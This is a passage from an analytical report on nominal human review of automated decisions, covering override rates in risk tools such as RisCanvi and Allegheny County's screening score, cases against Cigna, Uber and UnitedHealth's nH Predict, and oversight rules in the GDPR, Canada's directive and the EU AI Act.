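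That description is too vague to give an override rate. Some agreement is also to be expected, because the professionals supply the assessments from which the program calculates the risk. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals using VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. This may well be true of some of them, but frequent agreement alone doesn't prove it.

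Catalan officials reported that, in a 16-month test with 675 prisoners and a comparison group of 225, the reliability of predictions rose from 67% with clinical judgement alone to 75% with the algorithm, according to Eticas' *e-Riscanvi*. Government sources more recently told the newspaper Ara that the success rate was between 75% and 80%. By these figures, the tool is wrong for at least one inmate in five, but staff might still have good reason to follow it nearly every time, since nobody can know in advance which predictions are wrong.

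An experiment can test whether the tool helps people predict better, which the prison records can't show unless they include comparable decisions made without it. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants included crowd workers, students and professionals who use the real tool. The 2022 preprint reports that the tool systematically made predictions more accurate. But no participant would be held responsible if they overrode a score and the prisoner reoffended.

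RisCanvi has been in use for about 15 years. Castillo Ocaranza, one of the researchers in the experiment, says it is about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If that is right, professionals who defer to it will more often help a prisoner's case for parole than harm it.

### Review times at Cigna

Records of review time can be informative even when no override rate has been published. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its system, PxDx, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

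At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds.

The average could include some careful reviews, but only a few. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours reading files for five minutes each, they would have read 1,200 files, or 1 in 250. These figures can't be converted into an override rate because they cover only denials, not the flagged claims that a doctor looked at and decided to pay.

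Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine, relatively cheap tests and that the review takes place after patients have received their care. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds adds no medical judgement to them, whatever the software is called.

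Speed matters more when the list is wrong, as it was in one case ProPublica describes. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary because it had confirmed a deficiency. One case can't establish an error rate, and appeals are a poor guide to it because few people make them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

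Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the California case proceed. The health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, because Cigna had presented evidence that the system had not denied their claims. He was ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations and had not yet determined how the doctors worked. By August 2026 the two sides had exchanged most of their documents and were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

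### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Staff at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline departed from their scores much more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, when a software fault made some displayed scores wrong. They excluded referrals without a score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those linked to open investigations.

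The tool flagged the highest-risk referrals for "mandatory" investigation, but a worker could close one without investigating if a supervisor approved. Workers investigated 66% of the flagged referrals, an override rate of 34%. They investigated 57% of those flagged because of the fault, an override rate of 43%. The difference in investigation rates between correct and mistaken flags must be larger than these 9 points, because the 66% includes the mistaken ones.

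Workers still investigated more than half of the referrals flagged by mistake, but not all of those decisions were necessarily over-reliance. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so many of these families may have been just below the threshold for a flag. Workers investigated about 45% of all referrals, and a family can need a visit without being in the highest-risk group.

Outcomes after investigation support the workers' judgement. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the rest. The county has no such outcomes for families it never investigated, so this comparison can't identify cases that workers wrongly closed.

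The workers did take the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the referrals that a correctly working version would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall investigation rate barely changed, probably because the county had limited staff, so the tool mainly affected which families the county investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well partly because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with a score might be worse at spotting a faulty one. The study's recalculated scores were not always exactly what the screen should have shown, because facts about a family can change after a call, for example when the county identifies a different person as the abuser. The county has since fixed the faulty queries.

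### Judges and pretrial recommendations

US judges often depart from pretrial risk tools. In the Dane County trial, they departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases in which they saw it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

Kentucky's experience also shows how judges' use of the scores can change over time. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial benefit of the state's 2011 bail law had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no oversight of how they used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them. An experiment that ended after a few months would have missed this decline. But the decline is weaker evidence than the results of Dane County's random assignment, because judges, caseloads and types of crime may also have changed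 after the reform.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 working paper by Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after Kentucky adopted the tool. Judges overrode low-risk and moderate-risk results more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the tool more often.

Differences between counties can widen the gap between white and Black defendants even if every judge treats them alike. Suppose judges in one county follow 80% of lenient recommendations and judges in another follow 50%. If 80% of white defendants are in the first county and 80% of Black defendants are in the second, judges will follow 74% of lenient recommendations for white defendants and 56% for Black defendants. A statewide override rate would not show this difference or any unequal treatment within a courtroom.

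Even a tool that people often override can influence their decisions. Albright estimates that Kentucky's recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off, even though judges felt free to ignore it. The recommendation may have made leniency easier to defend if the defendant later committed a crime.

Some researchers see judges' discretion as an obstacle. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, argue that the way courts have implemented these tools has limited their progress. This is a good argument for following the tool more closely where it is more accurate than the judge, but in Dane County the tool alone made more errors than the judges.

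### Accuracy, deference and penalties

A low override rate can mean that the score is accurate, that reviewers defer to it, or that overriding it has downsides for them. All three may be true in the same office.

An accurate score does not by itself explain a low override rate, because reviewers judging independently would agree with it that often only if they were accurate too. Suppose a yes-or-no score is right in 95% of cases and reviewers working alone are right in 90%. The reviewers' first judgements must then differ from the score in at least 5% of cases, and in 14% if their mistakes are unrelated to the score's. If they overrode only 0.58% of scores, as in Poland, they would have deferred to the score in at least 88% of disagreements. The low override rate would then be a result of deference, even if deferring was sensible.

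The evidence that penalties discourage overrides is strongest in Poland, where staff disliked the tool but had to justify each change and feared their supervisors. Kentucky's judges faced no penalty and overrode often, which fits the same explanation. Allegheny County fits it less well, because workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral and still closed a third of them. The approval requirement may even have encouraged overrides, since a worker who obtained approval shared the responsibility with the supervisor. These comparisons are only suggestive, because judges and job counsellors differ in much more than the penalties they face for overriding.

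*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that affected how well staff could oversee it. An agency that attributed its low override rate only to individual psychology would miss most of these factors.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the records.

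| What to examine | If the score is accurate and reviewers independently agree | If reviewers defer | If departing is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides by type of case | Concentrated where the score is known to do badly | Rare everywhere | Concentrated where a reason is easy to document |
| Similar files on either side of a cut-off | Decisions change gradually | Decisions change abruptly | Decisions change abruptly, especially if only one side requires a justification |
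| A period of faulty scores | Overrides rise sharply | Overrides barely change | Overrides rise less than first judgements would suggest |
| Removal of the written justification | Little change | Little change | Overrides rise |

Breaking overrides down by type of case requires a lot of data. At Poland's rate, an agency would need about 17,000 cases to collect 100 overrides. It would also need to define how difficult a case is without using the reviewers' decisions, for example by checking how often the score had been wrong for similar people in the past.

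Comparing decisions on either side of a cut-off like Kentucky's requires fewer assumptions about difficulty. But an abrupt change in decisions at the cut-off would not show whether reviewers trusted the label or were afraid to contradict it.

Faulty scores offer a more direct test, but agencies often discover faults long after the decisions. To learn from them, an agency has to store both the score the reviewer saw and the information needed to recalculate it. If it keeps only the corrected score, a reviewer who followed the faulty score will appear in the records to have overridden the system.

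An agency could test whether having to justify overrides deters staff from making them by dropping the requirement for a random half of its staff. If that half's override rate rose from 0.6% to 6% while the other half's stayed the same, the requirement had been suppressing most overrides. The agency would then have to check a sample of the additional overrides against the full files, because staff who don't have to give a reason may override scores carelessly.

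## Inspections and court cases about nominal human review

Rejected applicants, regulators and judges usually can't run experiments on an organisation's staff, so they have to rely on documents and testimony to show that the person who signed a decision did not make it. This evidence covers what reviewers could see, what they could change, and what happened to those who disagreed with the system. The organisation holds nearly all of it, so it matters a great deal whether the organisation has to prove that its review was real or the other side has to prove that it wasn't.

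### The ICO's recruitment inquiry

*Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence that more than 30 employers voluntarily gave the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. Most regarded their tools as decision support because their procedures generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select candidates for the next stage.

Under such a procedure, a manager chooses everyone who progresses, but can do so by filling the interview list from the top of the dashboard, which rejects everyone further down without considering them. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying disproportionately on the scores when there were many applications. Some managers rubber-stamped the scores of weaker candidates, and in some cases they did not intervene at all.

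The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The makers of the tools may not have intended this either, since the ICO had noted in an earlier report on developers that many providers did not design or market their tools to make decisions.

The ICO's case of the red, amber and green ratings shows how one hiring round can include both meaningful and nominal human review. Suppose the tool rates 60 of 400 applications green, 140 amber and 200 red. The manager reads the answers in all the green applications and 40 of the amber ones, then rejects the other 300 after a glance at the colour.

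| Candidates | What the manager does | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 green | Reads the answers and weighs them with the rating | Meaningful human involvement, even for those rejected |
| 40 amber | The same | Meaningful human involvement |
| 100 amber | Rejects them unread | Sole reliance, by the reasoning the ICO applies to the reds |
| 200 red | Glances at the rating and rejects them | Sole reliance |

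A person decided only a quarter of the cases, but that quarter included everyone who got an interview. An inspector who pulled the files of successful candidates would find only careful reviews. The inspector would have to sample the rejections to detect the problem.

The ICO expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to accept that some decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. In this example, the first option means reading 300 more applications, which would take 20 hours at four minutes each and remove much of the reason for buying the tool.

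According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO has ordered some employers to fix their practices, and 16 companies have acted on its recommendations. Employers willing to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, which would make these practices more common elsewhere. They may also use these tools unusually heavily.

### The Uber rulings

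Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after concluding that they had committed fraud. It notified them without any personal contact, and they lost their income from the app, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Uber regarding automated individual decision-making* puts the number of drivers at four. The drivers argued that Uber had broken Article 22 of the GDPR by dismissing them through automated processing alone.

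Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software flagged possible fraud, and staff on a specialist risk team in Krakow then checked the cases manually. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes two team members working under internal protocols. As described, this review was more thorough than the recruiting manager's, with two trained people, a written procedure and a defined question to answer.

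The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its human review in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that on 4 April 2023 the appeal court found the review to be no more than a symbolic act. The drivers won because the court expected Uber to demonstrate what its reviewers had contributed, and Uber had not shown that they did anything more substantial. The court did not need to find that the reviewers never looked at the cases.

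That was hard to demonstrate because the drivers had no hearing. A driver could have explained that an odd route was due to a closed road, but reviewers who never spoke to the driver had to judge the route from much the same data as the software. The protocols could help Uber's case if they listed the evidence to check and so left the reviewer a decision to make, but could hurt it if they prescribed dismissal for a given pattern.

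The Court of Appeal also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers* (Faragher, 2023) reports that in October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The penalty was for failing to provide the information, not for the dismissals. Uber still maintained that a human team had reviewed the dismissals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

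On the same day as the dismissal ruling, the Court of Appeal decided a companion case about drivers' access to data on how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. WIE International has since alleged, in a 2026 Dutch class action, that Uber's system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human intervention. If that is correct, there would be no human review for a court to assess.

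### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, uses it for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. Patients and the estates of patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors to end their cover.

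The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the family's account in Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The company admits that it insured him and that his records show the fractures, but denies that the algorithm ended his coverage.

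No court has yet decided which side is right about how the tool was used.

| Issue | The patients' allegation | UnitedHealth's answer | Position in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denied care | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Only doctors deny care, and they do not rely on the tool | Undecided |
| Freedom to depart from the tool | Staff had to follow it or risk dismissal | Denied | Undecided, but the company must hand over records on incentives and discipline |
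| Accuracy | Patients win over 90% of appeals against denials | Denied | Undecided |
| Appeals | Patients who win receive a new denial immediately | Denied | The judge assumed it was true in order to let the case proceed |

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law governs how insurers decide on cover and overrides state laws on the same subject (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court can check whether the company kept that promise without ruling on whether any denial was medically reasonable.

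This makes the case an unusually direct test of who decided, since in principle a breach of the contract depends on whether a doctor or software made the denial, not on whether the denial was medically correct. The 90% figure therefore matters less than its prominence suggests. Potter explains that it is the share of challenged denials that patients overturned, and that according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 denials that nobody re-examined. The reversals would also not show whether a doctor or the tool made the original mistake.

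#### The company's account of its process

Tunheim noted that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. The company gave more detail in February 2026 in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. According to the memorandum, about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stay. They can approve further care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether more care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually and applies Medicare's criteria.

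Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The company says that coordinators set the review schedule by their own clinical judgement, and that only doctors decide whether to stop paying.

Even if all of this is accurate, the tool could affect who loses cover. For example, two patients might be recovering equally slowly but have predicted stays of 17 and 30 days. If coordinators schedule reviews shortly before the predicted discharge, the first patient's case could reach a doctor almost two weeks sooner. Even if the doctor judged it carefully and without seeing the prediction, the first patient would face a possible denial while nobody was questioning the second patient's care. The agent in Anthropic's trial also had its main influence before the final recommendation. UnitedHealth could reasonably argue that an influence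 on timing doesn't break its promise about who makes decisions.

The patients allege a much stronger influence. According to Potter, internal documents showed that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so coordinators would have almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, a coordinator could extend one stay by four days when another ended four days early, but would still be under pressure to keep the caseload as a whole close to the projections. Either way, coordinators would have less freedom to approve more care than their formal authority suggests.

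#### Documents that could prove nominal review

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which internal records the patients could have. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce:

- policies and training materials from 2017 onwards, two years before it began using the tool;
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and the doctors who make recommendations on this care;
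- documents on the tool's goals, including whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- records of the company's internal AI review board;
- projected savings on this type of care from the purchase of naviHealth.

Elkins refused to order the release of the source code, data and medical guidelines behind the tool. The contract claims depend on how staff used the predictions, which the code would not show. Whether the model replaced the doctors does not depend on how accurate it was.

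The early documents allow a comparison of UnitedHealth before and after it adopted the tool. Elkins cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is relevant but doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because a new organisation took over the reviews at the same time, and stricter doctors could have produced the same increase. Records showing that managers began to discipline coordinators for exceeding predicted stays would connect the tool to the decisions much more directly.

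#### Status in late 2026

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action and said the case should be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because at a hearing on 1 September Elkins extended the deadline for the patients' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group (2026), in *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, repeated its denials and argued that the case was unsuitable for a class action. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

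### Comparing the signs of nominal review

The cases draw on six main signs, and each is better at disproving a real decision than at proving one.

| Sign | Example | What would count strongly against real review | Why its absence proves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | naviHealth's coordinators can approve care but not deny it | The reviewer cannot enter a different result | The recruiting manager could have progressed a red candidate and never did |
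| Time spent | Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial | Too little time to read anything | A long review may have been spent justifying the score |
| Access to the file | Uber's reviewers did not hear from the drivers | The reviewer saw only the system's output | The recruiting manager had every answer on screen |
| Written reasons | UnitedHealth's notices to patients | Identical reasons for very different cases | Someone may have written detailed reasons afterwards |
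| Treatment of low scorers | The ICO's candidates rated red | Nobody opens their files | Staff may open the files and still defer to the rating |
| Consequences of departing from the score | The reported 1% target at naviHealth | Managers punish departures whatever the patient's condition | Staff may defer without any pressure |

An organisation's policy can give staff formal authority to override a machine's output, but the consequences they face for doing so show whether they can use it in practice. Those consequences are harder for outsiders to discover than the policy, because the evidence is in appraisals and emails that a rejected applicant never sees. In the nH Predict case, a court had to order the company to produce these records about its care coordinators.

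Outsiders checking a human review may find few written reasons for the decision. When UnitedHealth stops paying for a nursing facility, the patient receives a notice whose content Medicare regulates, so standard wording in it is not suspicious. According to the company's filing, patients get a detailed explanation only if they appeal, so for the others there may be no detailed letter to compare with the file. An explanation that the company prepares for an appeal may also reflect how it defends the denial rather than what the doctor was thinking at the time.

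How the company treats low scorers is the most useful sign for an inspector with little time, because real and nominal reviewers are most likely to treat them differently. But checking this requires comparing groups, and a single claimant usually has only their own file. The Uber drivers won without such a comparison because Uber failed to show that a real review took place. The UnitedHealth patients have to prove that the company broke its contract, so they need its internal records.

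### How often nominal review occurs

These cases came to light because someone had reason to suspect a problem. The ICO prioritised recruitment because it saw risks there, an organisation that campaigns on workers' data supported the drivers, and the insurance suits followed reporting on internal documents. Such cases can show that nominal review happens and how it works, but not how often it happens, because organisations whose staff review every file carefully give people little reason to sue.

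Many instances of nominal review probably never reach a regulator or court, because a candidate who receives a standard rejection seldom learns that nobody read their answers, and most patients never appeal. The number of known cases is therefore not an upper limit on how often nominal review happens either.

The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. This suggests that automated rejection is common, but the figure is self-reported and leaves out employers who believe that a person decides when nobody reads the file. To estimate how many such employers there are, a regulator would have to select employers at random and compel each to hand over the logs for a random sample of its rejections.

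## Rules that require human review of high-impact decisions

Rules on human review of high-impact decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, impose three kinds of duty. Some require a person to review every case before the decision takes effect. Some require a review afterwards if the affected person asks for one. Others require staff to supervise the system as a whole and be able to overrule or stop it, but do not require anyone to review each case.

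If a benefits system wrongly refuses 300 claimants, human review before every decision gives all 300 a chance to have the error corrected. Review on request helps only those who complain. Supervision may help all of them, but only if somebody notices the pattern of wrongful refusals.

| Rule | Duty | Who must act | When | Which decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Review on request | The organisation responsible for the decision | After the decision | Solely automated high-impact decisions based on a contract or consent |
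| UK Article 22C | Review on request | The organisation responsible for the decision | After the decision | Solely automated high-impact decisions |
| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV | Review before every decision | A federal official | Before the decision | Federal administrative decisions with high or very high impact |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Supervision of the system | The provider designs for it and the deployer staffs it | While the system is in use | Decisions that involve a high-risk AI system |
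| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Review before every action | Two people | Before anyone acts on a match | Remote biometric identification |

### Review on request in the EU and the UK

Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires an organisation that automates a high-impact decision under the contract or consent exception to at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies instead on a law that authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

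A loan applicant can point out that a recorded debt belongs to someone else, and a human has to consider it. The GDPR normally gives the organisation a month to respond. It doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend on the case, or require the reviewer to be independent of the team that runs the system. The EU regulators' joint guidelines add that the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds.

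The UK's Article 22C has similar safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The duty to inform matters because people who don't know that software refused them have no reason to ask for a human. (The EU has information duties elsewhere in the GDPR.)

These safeguards matter more in the UK than they used to. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), the rules in force since 5 February 2026 permit automated decisions with safeguards, unless the decision involves special category data such as health or ethnicity. An employer that once needed an exception to automate a rejection can now often do so without one, and the applicant's main protection is the chance to object afterwards.

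### A human final decision in Canada

Canada's federal government bases the level of human involvement required in a decision on the decision's likely impact. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department may automate decisions at Levels I and II, whose effects are usually reversible and short-lived. Level III decisions have high impacts that are hard to reverse, and Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often permanent. For both, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision.

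A department completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, to find a project's impact level, and publishes the results. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and a project that scores above 50% reaches Level III. Another 41 questions cover mitigation. If the project earns at least 80% of those points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score.

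That deduction can determine whether a human must make the final decision. A project with 92 risk points scores 54% and falls in Level III. Strong mitigation lowers its score to 78.2 points, or 46%, which puts it in Level II, where the department may automate the final decision. Some mitigation questions concern audit trails and recourse, which would help a claimant with an unusual case, but others concern consultation and data quality, which probably would not.

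The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that departments record human overrides and complaints and use these records to find and correct problems. It also proposed that ways of challenging a decision be timely, effective and easy to access.

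### Supervision under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits.

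Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor its credit model and step in when something looks wrong, while most applications are decided without human intervention. The bank would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification is important because two-person crews in Skitka's flight simulations caught no more automation errors than students working alone. Two officers who see the same faces and the same high match score could easily make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the two-person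 check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22, which is still under negotiation. The new dates are:

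- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices;
- 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use.

Private employers and lenders have no such final deadline for older systems. A recruitment tool that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The regulation also softened the general duty of providers and deployers to train staff. They previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to help staff develop it.

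### The AI Act's automation-bias clause

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The legislative history hardly explains the reason for this requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier found a fuller discussion in an opinion of the European Parliament. The opinion cited experiments and warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final text left out this discussion.

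Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the clause puts the duty on the wrong party. A provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, staffing and consequences of a mistake, all of which affect automation bias. If an employer gives a manager 400 applications to review in an afternoon, even a well-designed warning can fail. They think courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26(2), although that article does not mention automation bias.

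The clause is also hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might argue that it complied by putting a warning in the manual, whether or not anyone took it in. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that the provider failed in its duty. But a single decision is rarely enough to prove that the bias occurred, and rerunning the review as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive.

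Automation bias is hard to prove from a single decision. For example, a hiring tool's provider might treat a shortlist as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool shortlists four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer sees this and lets the list stand. They may have deferred to the tool, or they may have looked at the candidates and concluded that the list was fair. EU discrimination law doesn't set a fixed percentage for fairness, so nobody can establish that the overseer made a mistake, let alone that automation bias caused it. Time stamps for a whole caseload would give a regulator better evidence than a single shortlist.

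Enforcing the clause strictly could also lead overseers to reject correct outputs, because a provider anxious to show compliance might attach doubts to every output. The provider would be safer, but the extra errors would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for requiring such an expensive measure everywhere.

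### The EDPS report and checklist

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes assumptions that make oversight seem more effective than it is. One is that a system will refer unusual cases to a human, although many systems have no mechanism for doing so. Another is that the humans involved have the power to change anything. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

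The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An organisation should then plan its safeguards as if the system were acting alone. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law, but it would spare an organisation from working out which reviewers are really deciding.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned the report into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Four of its measures address problems found in the experiments and operating records.

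**Workload limits.** Each operator has a maximum quota per shift and does no other tasks while reviewing. The checklist gives no number, but an institution can calculate one from the time it takes to review a file. At ten minutes per file, an operator can review 42 files in a seven-hour shift. A quota of 200 would leave about two minutes per file.

The checklist calls for the institution to record and analyse every override. Override records don't reveal wrong scores that operators accepted, so the checklist also calls for audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes. Such a sample would have included red-rated candidates whose answers the ICO's recruiting manager never read.

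The institution regularly presents staff with simulated errors and measures how accurately and quickly they respond, but only where the test will not harm anyone or impair the operators' work.

The institution periodically has operators decide cases without the system to test their unaided accuracy. This test would detect a fall in the benefits officers' unaided accuracy from 82% to 70%, even though the override rate might not change.

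The checklist also recommends independent review by a second person for high-stakes decisions, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Most items have no threshold, so an institution could satisfy the workload item with a quota that makes careful reading impossible. The checklist also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator. Tracking it is useful for spotting changes, but making it a target would reward staff for rejecting correct scores.

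According to the EDPS, a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use, and its owner should fix it first. An agency that follows this advice can't answer every objection to a tool by saying that a person checks its output.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that agencies do give that answer, and that the rules encourage them to. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably.

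On his account, a rule that doesn't work is worse than having no rule. A promise of human review makes a flawed or controversial algorithm easier to adopt, because it seems to deal with the risk. When the algorithm then causes harm, its vendor and the agency can point out that an employee had the final say. The employee, who had little chance of catching the error, takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

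Green proposes making the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The hypothetical benefits office would struggle to meet that standard. Its officers' overrides made decisions slightly less accurate, so on that measure the office couldn't call their review a safeguard. It could give officers better information and test them again, automate the decisions openly, or abandon the score. The office couldn't choose among these options from the test result alone, because the score was more accurate than the officers working without it.

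Defenders of human review can reply that people bring context a system lacks. Hotline workers in Allegheny County used such context when they screened out many families with wrongly inflated scores. This reply is compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency whose staff use context well should be able to show that in a trial.

Human review can also give people a hearing. Accuracy tests do not measure this benefit, so an agency that uses it to justify review should also measure whether claimants were heard. Many review rules lead to an official signing off without ever hearing from the claimant, which does not provide this benefit.

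A third reason for keeping a person involved is that someone has to answer for the decision. A court can question an official about their reasons, and a legislature may reasonably prefer some human error to a transfer of power to machines. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias could reflect this preference. But holding an official accountable is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. Without these, the official becomes the scapegoat that Green warns about. The EDPS checklist calls for an investigation of underlying causes after a failure, which would include the role of the managers who set the quota.

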